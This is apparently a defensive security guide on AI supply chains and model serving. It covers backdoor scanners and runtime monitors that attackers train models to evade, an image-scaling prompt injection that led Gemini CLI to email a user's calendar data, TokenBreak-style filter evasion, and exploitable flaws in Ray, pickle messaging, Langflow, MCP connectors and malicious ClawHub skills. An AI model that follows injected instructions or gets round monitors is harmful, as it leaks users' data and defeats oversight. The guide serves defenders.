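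Other tools examine the weights directly. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes one that doesn't run the model. It ranks every token in the vocabulary by the traces that fine-tuning left in the weights, and in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the top token was part of the trigger. The researchers then trained 16 models to defeat the tool, as an attacker who knew how it worked might do, and it found none of the triggers.

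*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes Neural Sentinel, a scanner that combines several methods. On 22 models used during its development, the scanner labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored", and the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. In this test, a "backdoored" label was therefore useful, but a "suspicious" label gave almost no information.

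A trigger is easier to find when it is a single token or a short phrase and the model is small. *TokenScanner* (2026) tries every token in the vocabulary on LoRAs, small files that modify an image-generating model. It raised no false alarms on 120 harmless LoRAs in each test setting. Tokens similar to the trigger often activated the backdoor too, which gives a search more chances to succeed. However, an attacker can train a backdoor not to respond to these similar tokens.

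A monitor can also watch a model's internal values while the model runs, and it doesn't need to know the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple detectors separated normal behaviour from imminent bad behaviour almost perfectly in controlled experiments. They may not work on a different family of models or against an attacker who trained the backdoor to avoid them.

The monitor also has to check for the right signal. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model that switches from English to French when it reads a certain Latin phrase. Detectors trained to recognise the language still detected English in most of the later layers, even though the model was about to answer in French. A monitor that checked those layers for signs of French would have missed the switch.

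### Matching checks to attacks

| Where the backdoor enters | Most useful check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Read the loss calculation and compare the training graph with a signed copy | Changes elsewhere in the training software |
| Architecture | Look for unexplained components and direct paths from the input to late layers | A component that looks like a normal part of the design |
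| Exported graph | Convert the publisher's weights again and compare the graphs | A backdoor in the weights |
| Random numbers | Supply them independently and require proof that the trainer used them | Tampering with other parts of the training |
| Modified compiler | Rebuild the model with a verified official compiler | Backdoors that an official compiler activates |
| Official compiler | Compare both versions' answers to live requests | Attacks on requests that nobody compares |
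| Quantization | Test and scan the quantized file | Triggers that the tests and scans don't find |
| Chat template or wrapper | Compare every file with the publisher's original | A malicious original |
| Weights, including poisoned training data | Search for triggers | Variable triggers and attackers who know the tool |

The shop's team can start with the chat template, because criminals have already abused chat templates and comparing one takes a few minutes. It can then download Alibaba's own weights and do any conversion or quantization itself, rather than rely on a stranger's copy. Next, it can test a trigger scanner on a model with a known backdoor and on several clean ones, then run it on the finished model. A positive result is a good reason to choose another model, but a negative one rules out only the kinds of trigger that the scanner can find.

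The team should also limit what a hidden trigger could achieve. The program that displays the chatbot's answers can remove any link that doesn't lead to the shop's own website. If the chatbot later handles refunds, ordinary code can check that the order exists, that the amount is correct and that the money goes back to the original card. These rules apply to every answer, so they work even if nobody discovers the trigger.

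## Testing feature-processing and numerical code for logical flaws

A rule that limits a chatbot's refunds works only if the code behind it is correct. The code that prepares a model's input and calculates its output must also be correct, and it can contain errors even if nobody has tampered with it.

### Why wrong results go unnoticed

*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) divides bugs in these libraries into crashes and silent bugs. A silent bug has no immediate symptom, such as a crash, an error message or an endless loop, so finding one requires knowing the correct result. No general test can supply that result, because it depends on the function, its input and how the program calls it.

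Suppose the shop lets customers send photos of damaged goods, and its code swaps the red and blue channels before passing the photos to the model. The model then describes a red jacket as blue, but no program reports an error. Models also make mistakes when the code is correct, so the team may blame the model and never check the code.

### Pictures that change when they shrink

Programs often shrink a large photo before giving it to a model. When a photo of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels is reduced to 100 by 100, each new pixel replaces a block of 100 old ones. Nearest-neighbour resizing, the simplest method, copies one pixel from each block and ignores the other 99, so it uses only 1% of the photo. An attacker who changes those pixels controls the entire image the model receives, while a person looking at the full photo may notice only faint specks.

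Averaging all 100 pixels in each block removes this weakness. Brightness usually runs from 0 (black) to 255 (white). If an attacker blackens the one pixel that nearest neighbour reads in a white block, nearest neighbour returns 0, but the average is 252.45, still almost white. In general, changing m of the n pixels in a block moves the average by at most 255 × m/n. To turn the averaged pixel black, the attacker has to blacken the whole block, which makes it look black to a person too.

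Bilinear and bicubic resizing, two other common methods, fall in between. In their basic forms, they read 4 and 16 old pixels for each new one, which is 4% and 16% of this photo. Some libraries read a larger area when they shrink a picture more, and others don't, so you can't tell from the method's name alone whether it is safe.

Xiao and colleagues published the attack in 2019, when many image classifiers accepted pictures of only one size. In 2020, Quiring and colleagues explained why it works and which resizing methods resist it. Early attacks mostly hid one picture inside another to fool a classifier. Newer models can also read text in a picture and act on it, which makes the flaw more dangerous.

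Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) demonstrated an image-scaling attack on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The researchers connected it to Zapier, a service that links applications, using default settings that approved every action without asking. A user uploaded a harmless-looking image, and shrinking it revealed written instructions. The assistant followed them and emailed the user's calendar data to the attacker.

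The attack also worked on Gemini's website, Google Assistant on an Android phone and Genspark, another AI assistant. Vertex AI Studio, Google's tool for developers, kept showing the full-size image, so the user could not see what the model had received. A Black Hat Europe talk, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), extended the idea to other processing steps, including audio conversion.

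A team can test its own resizing code with 100 white images, blackening the top-left pixel of every 100-pixel block in the first image, the next pixel of every block in the second, and so on. Averaging makes every result almost white, while nearest neighbour makes one of the 100 completely black. The test should run through the whole application, because the model's library may shrink an image again after the team's code has resized it.

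Trail of Bits advises against relying on a resistant resizing method, because attackers can adapt to methods beyond the three common ones. Averaging also doesn't help if a person overlooks faint text that the model can read. The company prefers to reject oversized images rather than shrink them, and to show users exactly what the model receives. It most strongly recommends requiring a person's approval before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action.

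### Tiny images that use up memory

Image code can also fail by doing far too much work. vLLM, the shop's model server, lets a request set some processing options, such as how many pieces to cut an image into. Trail of Bits' *Issues found*, a list of flaws the company has reported to open-source projects, includes more than a dozen in which such options make vLLM do this with an image or video. Several let a tiny image grow into a huge amount of data before vLLM checked whether the prompt was too long. In another, a negative number of video frames switched off the limit on frames.

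In these cases vLLM had a limit, but applied it too late or didn't check for negative numbers. To find similar flaws, a team can send zero, negative and very large values for every option a request can set, and confirm that the server rejects them before it starts processing.

### Filters that read different text from the model

Many teams put a filter, often a small model, in front of a chatbot to block forbidden requests. The filter has its own tokenizer, which may split a message differently from the chatbot's. In 2025, HiddenLayer described an attack called TokenBreak, which adds a letter to certain words. This changed the filter's tokens enough that it no longer detected the forbidden request, though the chatbot could still interpret the message.

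A filter may also process less of the message than the chatbot does. Many small classifiers accept at most 512 tokens, and some programs silently cut off the rest. If a customer sends 600 tokens, the filter then checks only the first 512, while the chatbot processes all of them. In the two flaws in Skops, the library for saving scikit-learn models, the code likewise checked one thing and used another.

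The team can collect messages that the filter correctly blocks and alter them in ways that wouldn't mislead a human reader, such as misspelling a word, replacing a letter with a lookalike from another alphabet, or moving the request to the end of a long message. The filter should still block every version. To catch requests at the end of long messages, the team can have the filter check each message in overlapping pieces. The team should also clean up unusual characters once and give the same cleaned text to both models. Misspellings are harder to handle because nobody can list them all.

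### Feature stores and timing errors

A feature store is a shared database of model inputs that lets several teams use the same values without recalculating them. Feast is a well-known open-source example. Suppose the shop trains a classifier to spot fraudulent refund requests, and one feature is the number of refunds a customer received in the past 30 days.

A training example from 1 March has to use the refund count as it stood on 1 March. If the code looks up the latest count instead, it includes later refunds, and perhaps the outcome that the classifier is supposed to predict. Engineers call this leakage. The classifier does well in tests, because the test data contains the same mistake, but does badly on live requests, where later data isn't available yet.

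Late records cause a subtler leak of future information. If a refund happened on 28 February but reached the database on 2 March, a live system could not have used it for a prediction on 1 March. The store therefore needs to keep both the time the event happened and the time its record became available, and both must come before the prediction.

Old values can also cause trouble in daily use. If the store updates its counts each night, a customer who requests five refunds in one afternoon still has yesterday's count. A thief who knows the schedule can request many refunds before the next update.

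Access errors are easier to recognise. If the chatbot's account can read every customer's fraud record, a mistake in the chatbot can reveal those records. If the account can also write to the feature store, someone who controls the chatbot can change the classifier's decisions without changing the model. The team should log in with each account and try to read and change features that the account doesn't need.

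Searching for CVEs under a feature store's name may find access errors in the store's software, but it will miss most timing errors, which are in a team's own queries and never get a CVE. To look for these, the team can pick a hundred past predictions, rebuild their features from the records available when each prediction was made, and compare the results with the training data.

### Different code in training and in use

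Preprocessing code often exists twice, once in the researchers' training program and once in the server. The two versions can differ in small ways, such as whether a price is in euros or cents. The image library OpenCV loads colours in the order blue, green, red, while Pillow, another image library, uses red, green, blue. Trail of Bits notes that Pillow, PyTorch, OpenCV and TensorFlow also resize images differently, and that bugs in this code have hurt models' performance.

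Using the same code in training and on the server is safest. If that isn't possible, the team can save a few hundred raw inputs with the features that the training code produced from them. Before each release, the team can then run the server's code on the same inputs and investigate any difference in the features.

### The faults behind Claude's degraded answers

Even a large AI company can miss such errors for weeks. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. The first sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour. The second sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

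The third was a numerical error in the code that chooses the next token. Claude calculated a probability for each token in a 16-bit format, which keeps only two or three significant digits. For speed, the compiler for Google's TPU chips carried out some steps in a more precise 32-bit format. As a result, different steps could give different results for which token was the most probable, and the code sometimes left that token out of the choice.

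Suppose, for example, that the most likely token has a probability of 0.4010, which this 16-bit format rounds to about 0.4004. One step finds the highest probability in 32 bits and gets 0.4010. The next step keeps only tokens whose 16-bit probability is at least 0.4010, so it discards the most likely token.

Anthropic noticed missing tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers corrected the difference in precision and removed the workaround, which they no longer thought necessary. But the workaround had also masked a compiler bug that sometimes made a fast function for finding the most probable tokens return completely wrong results. This happened only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together), and the bug appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were on.

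Anthropic's tests missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that users complained about. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact function, which had become fast enough, and used 32-bit precision for more of the calculation.

### How many silent bugs researchers have found

Tambon and colleagues examined 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras in TensorFlow's public repository and found 77 reproducible silent bugs. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) argues that most research on such bugs has covered users' programs and framework libraries, leaving compilers understudied.

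Some compiler bugs appear only on a later call. A compiler saves the code it has produced and reuses it until something relevant changes, such as the size of the input. If it fails to detect the change, the second call gives a wrong result even though the first was correct. *Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers* (2026) collected 135 candidates from the bug reports of PyTorch, JAX, TensorFlow and MindSpore. It then excluded reports without evidence that an earlier call had mattered, so fewer than 135 were actual bugs of this kind.

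These counts can't show how common silent bugs are, because they include only the ones that somebody noticed and reported.

### Comparing two implementations

In differential testing, engineers check a result without knowing the right answer by calculating it twice, with different software or hardware, and comparing the results. For example, a team can run a model with and without a compiler, or on a GPU and a CPU. Anthropic's engineers reproduced the token-selection bug in a small example that failed on a TPU but gave correct results on a CPU.

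Two correct programs can still differ slightly because of rounding, so the test needs a tolerance. A common rule accepts results a and b if:

`|a − b| ≤ A + R·|b|`

The tolerance is the sum of a fixed allowance, A, which matters for numbers near zero, and a proportion, R, of the expected result. With A = 0.0001 and R = 0.001, a program that should return 2 may be off by up to 0.0021. A very small tolerance causes constant false alarms, while a large one hides real errors. The team can choose a tolerance by measuring how much the results differ between versions it already trusts.

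Comparing two programs' outputs doesn't show which program is wrong when they differ, and matching outputs can still be wrong because the programs may use the same faulty library or the people who wrote them may have misunderstood the same thing. For example, if the team's instructions say prices are in euros when they are in cents, two programs that follow the instructions will make the same mistake.

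### Random inputs and rules that must hold

Many bugs appear only with inputs that testers didn't think to try. A fuzzer generates inputs automatically, often by changing earlier ones to reach parts of the program that no test has run yet. For numerical code, the inputs should include empty lists, one-pixel images, extreme values and unusual batch sizes. The fuzzer should also call the same compiled function several times with different inputs.

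A fuzzer notices crashes by itself, but it needs help to recognise a wrong answer. It can compare two implementations or check a rule that must hold for every input. The shop's team could use rules like these:

| Code | Rule | Flaw it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Image resizing | Changing one pixel in a large block barely changes the result | The method skips most pixels |
| Tokenizer | Turning ordinary text into tokens and back gives the same text | Lost or altered characters |
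| Feature store | Adding a record dated tomorrow doesn't change yesterday's features | Leakage |
| Token selection | The most probable token is always among the candidates | The error in Claude's token selection |
| Model server | A request gives nearly the same probabilities alone as in a batch | Errors that depend on batch size |
| Compiled model | Every call gives nearly the same result as the uncompiled model | Outdated compiled code |

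Each rule catches only some mistakes. A resizing function that always returns a plain grey image passes the first rule, so the team also needs a few examples with known answers. Some tokenizers deliberately change text, for instance by converting it to lower case, so the team has to allow for this in the second rule.

*Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* describes TrainCheck, a tool that automatically infers rules for model training and checks for violations while a training program runs.

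### Finding logical flaws with AI

AI models can read code and work out what it is meant to do, which a fuzzer can't. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes an experiment on bugs that break a program's invariants, the often unwritten rules it should follow. The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the unpatched source code of four libraries with 21 known bugs. Pogorelec's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports how many bugs the model rediscovered, first from the code alone and then when it was also given the broken rule.

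| Method | Code alone | Code and the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The model reviews the code as an agent | 11 | 20 |
| The model tries to prove informally that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| The model helps a fuzzer | 0 | 1 |
| The model directs symbolic execution, which analyses many inputs at once as formulas | 0 | 2 confirmed, of 13 it noticed |

Supplying the rule nearly doubled the success of code review, so the team's table of rules is useful to an AI reviewer as well as a fuzzer. Newer models also did much better when given only the code. With agentic review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15.

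None of the four libraries is an AI framework. The closest is image-png, which reads image files and accounted for eight of the bugs. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each run, and the run succeeded if any of them triggered the bug, so the results don't show how many false alarms a developer would have to read. In a separate test, the researchers found new bugs in real software, including macOS and the Rust compiler.

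Large searches give a better estimate of the false-alarm rate. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, reports that Claude Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 potential vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 projects. Slashdot's *Mythos Detected 23,000 Vulnerabilities Across 1,000 OSS Projects* reports that outside security firms had reviewed about 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, or 91%. The rate may differ for the rest if the firms didn't choose their cases at random.

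Fixing bugs takes longer than finding them. Trail of Bits counts 2,036 potential bugs reported in 70 codebases through its AI-assisted project. Developers had accepted fixes for 466 (23%), and another 213 had proposed fixes pending. A team that runs an AI reviewer on its own code should therefore reserve time to check the reviewer's findings and fix the bugs.

### Machine-checked proofs

Testing can only sample the possible inputs, but a formal proof can cover all of them. A small, trusted program can check every step of the proof. Such proofs used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem.

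The libraries already had fuzz tests in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for testing open-source software. The project turned these tests into formal statements, which Claude proved. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for any input under 64 MB, each of the 239 test programs covered by the proofs finishes normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check.

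OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian account, puts the proofs at about 180 million lines. During this work, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a vulnerability in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. OpenNET names no AI library among the 123, so the shop's team shouldn't assume the proofs cover any of its own.

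Similar proofs would leave out much of what an AI system does. They apply to code compiled for RISC-V processors, which few AI servers use. They also don't cover errors that arise when several threads run at once, although most AI calculations run in parallel on graphics processors. The proofs mainly rule out crashes and memory errors, so a nearest-neighbour resizer that never crashes would pass.

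Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard, which rules out wrong results as well as crashes. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof covering everything a complete program does on x86, the processor family in most servers. Because the proof is about the finished machine code, it holds even if the compiler has bugs.

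Any proof that a program is correct still depends on the software beneath the program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing a proved version of zlib written in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. The fuzzer found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs, which the proof relied on but didn't cover.

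A proof also depends on someone stating the right rule. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, choosing what to prove becomes the hard part. The shop's team might prove that its code never approves a refund larger than the customer's payment. Even if the proof is valid, a customer who paid €50 could still get two €50 refunds. The rule should have limited the total refunded for the order.

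## Running model servers and agent frameworks

Correct refund code doesn't protect the shop if a stranger can send commands directly to the machine that runs it. The team has to run its packages and model as services that accept requests over a network, and the developers of many such services assumed only trusted colleagues would connect.

### What these programs do and where they listen

A model server puts incoming requests in a queue and processes several at once to keep the graphics processor busy. If a model is too large for one machine, the server splits it across several machines, which constantly exchange messages. An agent framework such as LangChain runs a model in a loop. It sends the model a task and a list of tools, which plug-ins can extend. It then carries out each tool call the model outputs and returns the result, until the model gives a final answer.

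Each service listens on one or more ports, which are numbered entry points for network connections. A program listening on the address 127.0.0.1 accepts connections only from its own machine, while one listening on 0.0.0.0 accepts them from every network the machine is on.

| Program | Usual port | What it accepts there |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | 8000 | Questions for the model and some administrative requests |
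| Ray dashboard | 8265 | Jobs containing any code |
| Ray cluster | 6379 | Other machines that want to join |
| llama.cpp's RPC server | 50052 | Parts of a model's calculations from another machine |
| Langflow | 7860 | Designs for agents, which can include Python code |

Ray, like vLLM, began at the University of California, Berkeley. In a research group, everyone who can reach the machines may already be allowed to run code on them, so a password adds work without keeping anyone out. According to vLLM's security documentation, traffic between machines running vLLM is still insecure by default, and operators should isolate those machines. A company can easily miss that advice when it rents a cloud machine with a public address and copies a start command from a tutorial.

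*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI services exposed to the internet, only 2% of them behind an HTTP login. Mysterium VPN sells network security, and the 2% figure may leave out services that check a key in some other way.

### Ray and missing authentication

Ray spreads Python programs across a cluster of machines. It runs whatever code a submitted job contains, and until late 2025 it had no built-in way to check who had submitted the job. The security company Bishop Fox (2023) reported this as a vulnerability, CVE-2023-48022, which has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022* marks the entry as disputed because Ray's developer, Anyscale, does not consider it a flaw.

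MITRE's *ShadowRay* dates the first known campaign against Ray servers from September 2023 to March 2024 and lists victims in education, cryptocurrency and biopharmaceuticals. The attackers mined cryptocurrency and stole data and passwords from thousands of servers.

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a new campaign by different attackers, who used Ray's own scheduler to spread their programs to every machine in a cluster. The attackers kept processor use to about 60% so that nobody would notice a slowdown. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed 0% GPU use while a hidden miner occupied 23.9 GB of GPU memory. Operators can check for this by comparing the dashboard with the GPU driver's figures.

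By then, more than 200,000 Ray servers were visible on the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed only some as vulnerable or compromised, and others were decoys researchers had set up to attract attackers.

Anyscale released token authentication in Ray 2.52.0 on 26 November 2025. Every machine and user of a cluster shares one secret token, and Ray refuses requests without it. The same release fixed CVE-2025-62593, a flaw affecting developers who ran Ray on their own laptops. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, explains that Ray tried to reject requests from web pages by checking the text a browser sends to identify itself, but Firefox and Safari let a page change that text. A malicious page or advertisement could run commands on the laptop by changing the text and tricking the browser into treating the attacker's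 site and the laptop's Ray server as the same site.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added this second flaw to its list of vulnerabilities under active attack on 17 August 2026, almost nine months after the fix. It gave federal civilian agencies three days to deal with it.

### Who should make the server safe

Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argues that Ray's purpose is to run other people's code. Anyone who can send a request to the dashboard can submit a job, so a bug that also runs code lets them do nothing they couldn't already do. Protection therefore has to come from the network outside Ray. Anyscale had held back from adding a login because it feared users would trust "the facade of security" and stop isolating their clusters, but it promised one in November 2023 and delivered it two years later.

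Many researchers respond that people run software with its default settings. Ray 2.52.0 left the token check off unless the operator switched it on. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* rates the severity of that default at 9.3. VulnCheck also gave the default a separate CVE. But according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), MITRE had that identifier withdrawn because the default was not a valid vulnerability under Anyscale's security model and the identifier conflicted with the disputed CVE from 2023.

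The CVE's "disputed" label matters to operators. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* found that most scanners that check installed versions did not warn about the CVE, so a team could scan an open cluster and see no problem. There was also no corrected version to install.

Anyscale is right that no update can make Ray safe for strangers to use, because Ray is designed to run its users' code. A token also offers limited protection, since according to Ray's documentation it never expires and crosses the network unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption. But the number of visible servers rose enormously even though Ray's documentation warned users to isolate their clusters. Ray's growing popularity probably explains part of the rise, but a warning that so many people miss is poor protection. The laptop flaw also showed that a server can be attacked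 without being on the public internet.

Anyscale has since moved towards the researchers' position. Version 2.59 turns the token on by default for clusters on a single machine, and 2.61 extends this to all clusters. Upgrading to 2.59 can still leave a cluster unprotected, because one common start command (`ray start --head`) starts it without a token if none exists, and only writes a warning to the log.

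### Pickle messages between machines

When machines share the work of running a model, they have to send each other Python objects. ZeroMQ, a popular messaging library, has a convenient function for receiving them, `recv_pyobj`, which treats whatever arrives as a pickle and loads it. Since a pickle can run code as it loads, anyone who can connect to the port receiving these objects can take over the machine.

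Oligo Security noticed this flaw in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, then found nearly identical code in servers from NVIDIA, Microsoft, Modular and the vLLM and SGLang projects. Oligo's *ShadowMQ* attributes the similarity to copying. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's server borrowed from both. The Hacker News (2025) names Meta's code as the root cause, but the copying that Oligo documents in detail starts with vLLM.

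A CVE names one product, so a fix in vLLM triggers no warning for users of SGLang. The same pattern has kept appearing since.

| Software | Disclosed | Severity | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | October 2024 | 6.3 or 9.3, depending on the assessor | JSON replaced pickle |
| vLLM | May 2025 | 8.0 | A new engine became the default |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | May 2025 | 8.8 or 9.3 | Version 0.18.2 checks who sent each message |
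| LeRobot | April 2026 | 9.3 | Version 0.6.0 |
| SGLang, backup feature | July 2026 | 9.1 | No fixed version in the public notice |
| LMDeploy | August 2026 | 9.3 | Version 0.16.0 |
| LMCache | October 2026 | Critical | Reports conflict |

The fixes vary in strength. Meta and Modular switched to formats that hold only data, which removes the problem. NVIDIA kept pickle but made each sender attach a code computed with a shared secret key. This blocks senders who lack the key, but an attacker who takes over one machine can use its key against the others. DigiconAsia notes that vLLM's older engine remains vulnerable, so the new default doesn't protect teams that still use the older one.

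Microsoft's research server, Sarathi-Serve, had no fix when Oligo Security published its findings, and SGLang's fixes were incomplete. Orca Security later found three more flaws in SGLang with the same cause and counted over 20 places where its code loads pickles. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) describes a flaw in another part of SGLang.

LeRobot, Hugging Face's robotics software, has the same weakness, though it doesn't involve ZeroMQ here. A robot's computer sends camera images and sensor readings to a more powerful machine, which runs the model and sends back movement commands. According to The Hacker News (2026), both sides loaded pickles from unencrypted connections that required no login. An attacker on the network could therefore run code on the server or on the computer controlling the robot. Storing the model as safetensors doesn't prevent this, because the pickles arrive in network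 messages. Positive Technologies' *Lerobot · Lerobot · CVE-2026-25874* lists all versions before 0.6.0 as affected.

LMDeploy, another model server, checked the type of the object in each message only after loading it, according to VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization*. This was too late, because loading a pickle can run code.

The most recent flaw is in LMCache, an add-on that saves vLLM from repeating calculations. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that no fix existed, whereas OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) lists versions from 0.3.9 up to, but not including, 0.5.6 as affected. A team should read the project's release notes before relying on 0.5.6. The attack works only if LMCache's multiprocess server listens on an address that other machines can reach.

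A developer can look for this pattern in any server by searching its source code for `recv_pyobj` and `pickle.loads` and checking whether the data comes from a network connection.

### From a leaked name to a takeover in Triton

NVIDIA's Triton is a model server that runs models from many frameworks. In August 2025, Wiz described how an attacker without a password could combine three modest flaws to take it over.

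Triton's main program uses a block of shared memory to exchange data with a helper that runs Python models. The block's name is supposed to stay private, but Triton returned it in an error message if someone sent a very large request. Triton also lets users register their own shared memory to speed up large transfers, and it didn't check whether the block they named was theirs. An attacker could register Triton's private block, then read and alter the data inside it to make the server run the attacker's code.

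The three flaws have severity scores of 8.1, 7.5 and 5.9, so a team that patches only flaws rated 9 or more would have left all three unpatched. Wiz reported them on 15 May 2025, and 81 days later NVIDIA announced that version 25.07 fixed them. Reviewers can look for similar chains by sending oversized and malformed requests and checking the error messages for file paths, memory names and keys. They can then try those names in every request that accepts one.

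### Frameworks that run text as code

Langflow lets people build agents by connecting blocks on a screen, and some blocks contain Python code that the user writes. Older versions had a function for checking this code for mistakes, which anyone could call without logging in. The check processed function definitions without running the whole program, but Python runs parts of a definition immediately, so an attacker could put code in those parts and the server would run it.

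CVE-2025-3248, a flaw in Langflow, has a severity score of 9.8. Langflow 1.3.0 fixed it by requiring a login. Censys, which scans the internet, found 466 exposed Langflow servers in April 2025, and CISA confirmed attacks the next month.

A similar flaw, CVE-2026-33017, followed in March 2026. Langflow lets users publish an agent for anyone to try, so that feature cannot require a login. But if a visitor included a new design in the request, Langflow ran it instead of the published one. Sysdig, a security company, saw the first attacks within about 20 hours of the announcement, so a weekly update would have been too slow.

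In 2023, the arithmetic component of LangChain, the framework in the shop's chatbot, used a model to turn a question into Python and then ran the result. A user could word a question so that the model wrote a harmful program. The developers switched to numexpr, a library for evaluating formulas, but numexpr passed text to Python's `eval` function and soon needed a fix too.

In December 2025, the security company Cyata reported a flaw in LangChain, rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity. LangChain marks its saved objects with a label, but it didn't distinguish its own labels from identical ones in a user's or model's text. When a program saved such text and loaded it again, LangChain could treat the text as an object and put secret keys from the machine's environment into it. Versions 1.2.5 and 0.3.81 fixed this.

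The shop's team can search its framework for code that runs text as Python or as operating-system commands, and trace whether a customer's message or the model's answer can reach that code. Where possible, the team should replace it with fixed functions. For a refund, for example, the model can supply the order number and ordinary code can calculate the amount.

### Connectors that give agents tools

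The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a shared format that lets agents discover and use tools. An MCP server is a connector program that offers actions such as searching email or changing a database. It often holds the password for the service it connects to.

The software that connects an agent to a server can put the agent at risk. In July 2025, the security company JFrog found a flaw rated 9.6 out of 10 for severity in mcp-remote, a program that links agents to MCP servers on other machines. When a server asked the user to log in, mcp-remote passed the server's login address to the operating system without checking it properly, so a malicious server could hide a command in the address. People had downloaded the package more than 437,000 times before version 0.1.16 fixed the flaw.

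A connector can also become malicious in a later update. The first 15 versions of postmark-mcp, an unofficial connector for sending email, worked normally. In September 2025, Koi Security found that the next version secretly copied every message to the developer's address. The attack didn't require a software flaw because users had already given the connector permission to send their email.

*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that LiteLLM's MCP entry point accepted any made-up token as a valid login, and that this worked on hundreds of public servers. A separate flaw let someone with administrator access use a feature for writing custom safety filters to run code with full control of the machine. Of roughly 3,000 public LiteLLM servers, 9.6% accepted a default master key or required no login.

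### Malicious skills on ClawHub

A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent follows to do a task. ClawHub is a public registry of skills for OpenClaw, an agent that runs on people's own computers and can use their files, email and browser.

In February 2026, Koi Security examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 of them (12%) malicious, 335 of which came from a single campaign. These skills posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers and video downloaders. Their instructions told the user to install a "prerequisite". On a Mac, this was a program that stole passwords and wallets. The skill folder could look harmless because the malware was stored elsewhere, as with the fake Privacy Filter repository on Hugging Face.

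A few days later, Snyk, another security company, checked 3,984 skills from ClawHub and a second registry and confirmed that 76, about 2%, were malicious. The two companies used different methods and samples, so the lower share doesn't show that the problem had shrunk. ClawHub's operators soon began sending uploads to VirusTotal, a service that runs many malware scanners. This helps catch known malware, but plain-language instructions to fetch a file from a website can look like ordinary documentation.

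The team should therefore vet a skill as it would a model repository, and read the written instructions as carefully as the code.

Even a tool with no malicious code can do harm if its permissions are too broad. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend narrow permissions, structured requests, human approval and a log of actions. The shop's chatbot needs a tool that looks up one order for the logged-in customer. A tool that runs any database query would let it answer the same questions, but an instruction hidden in a message could make the chatbot use that tool to access every customer's records.

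### Securing a service step by step

1. **Find what is exposed.** List the listening ports on every machine, including laptops and test servers, then scan the company's public addresses from an outside connection. Anyscale offers a tool that checks Ray's ports, the Ray Open Ports Checker. To confirm that the scan works, open a harmless test service on a spare port and see whether the scan finds it.
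2. **Isolate it.** Make each service listen on 127.0.0.1 or a private address, and let only the machines that need it connect. Saglam advises searching configuration files for `--dashboard-host=0.0.0.0`, which exposes Ray's dashboard to every network. Repeat the outside scan, and also try to connect from an office computer that shouldn't have access. Reading the firewall's rules isn't enough, because Docker, a common tool for running containers, can open ports that the firewall appears to block.
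3. **Require a login.** Send a request with no key, one with a wrong key and one with the right key. Only the last should work. On Ray, a job without a token should fail with the message "Missing authentication token", according to Ray's documentation. On vLLM, test several addresses, because its key protects only those that begin with `/v1`.
4. **Remove credentials.** Delete any password or cloud key that the service doesn't need. Then log in as the account that runs the service and try to open the order database, request cloud credentials and contact an outside website. Each attempt should fail unless the service needs that access.
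5. **Patch it.** Install the fixed version, restart the service and ask the running program for its version, since an old process can keep running after an update. Saglam also recommends checking lock files, container images, build machines and old notebook environments.

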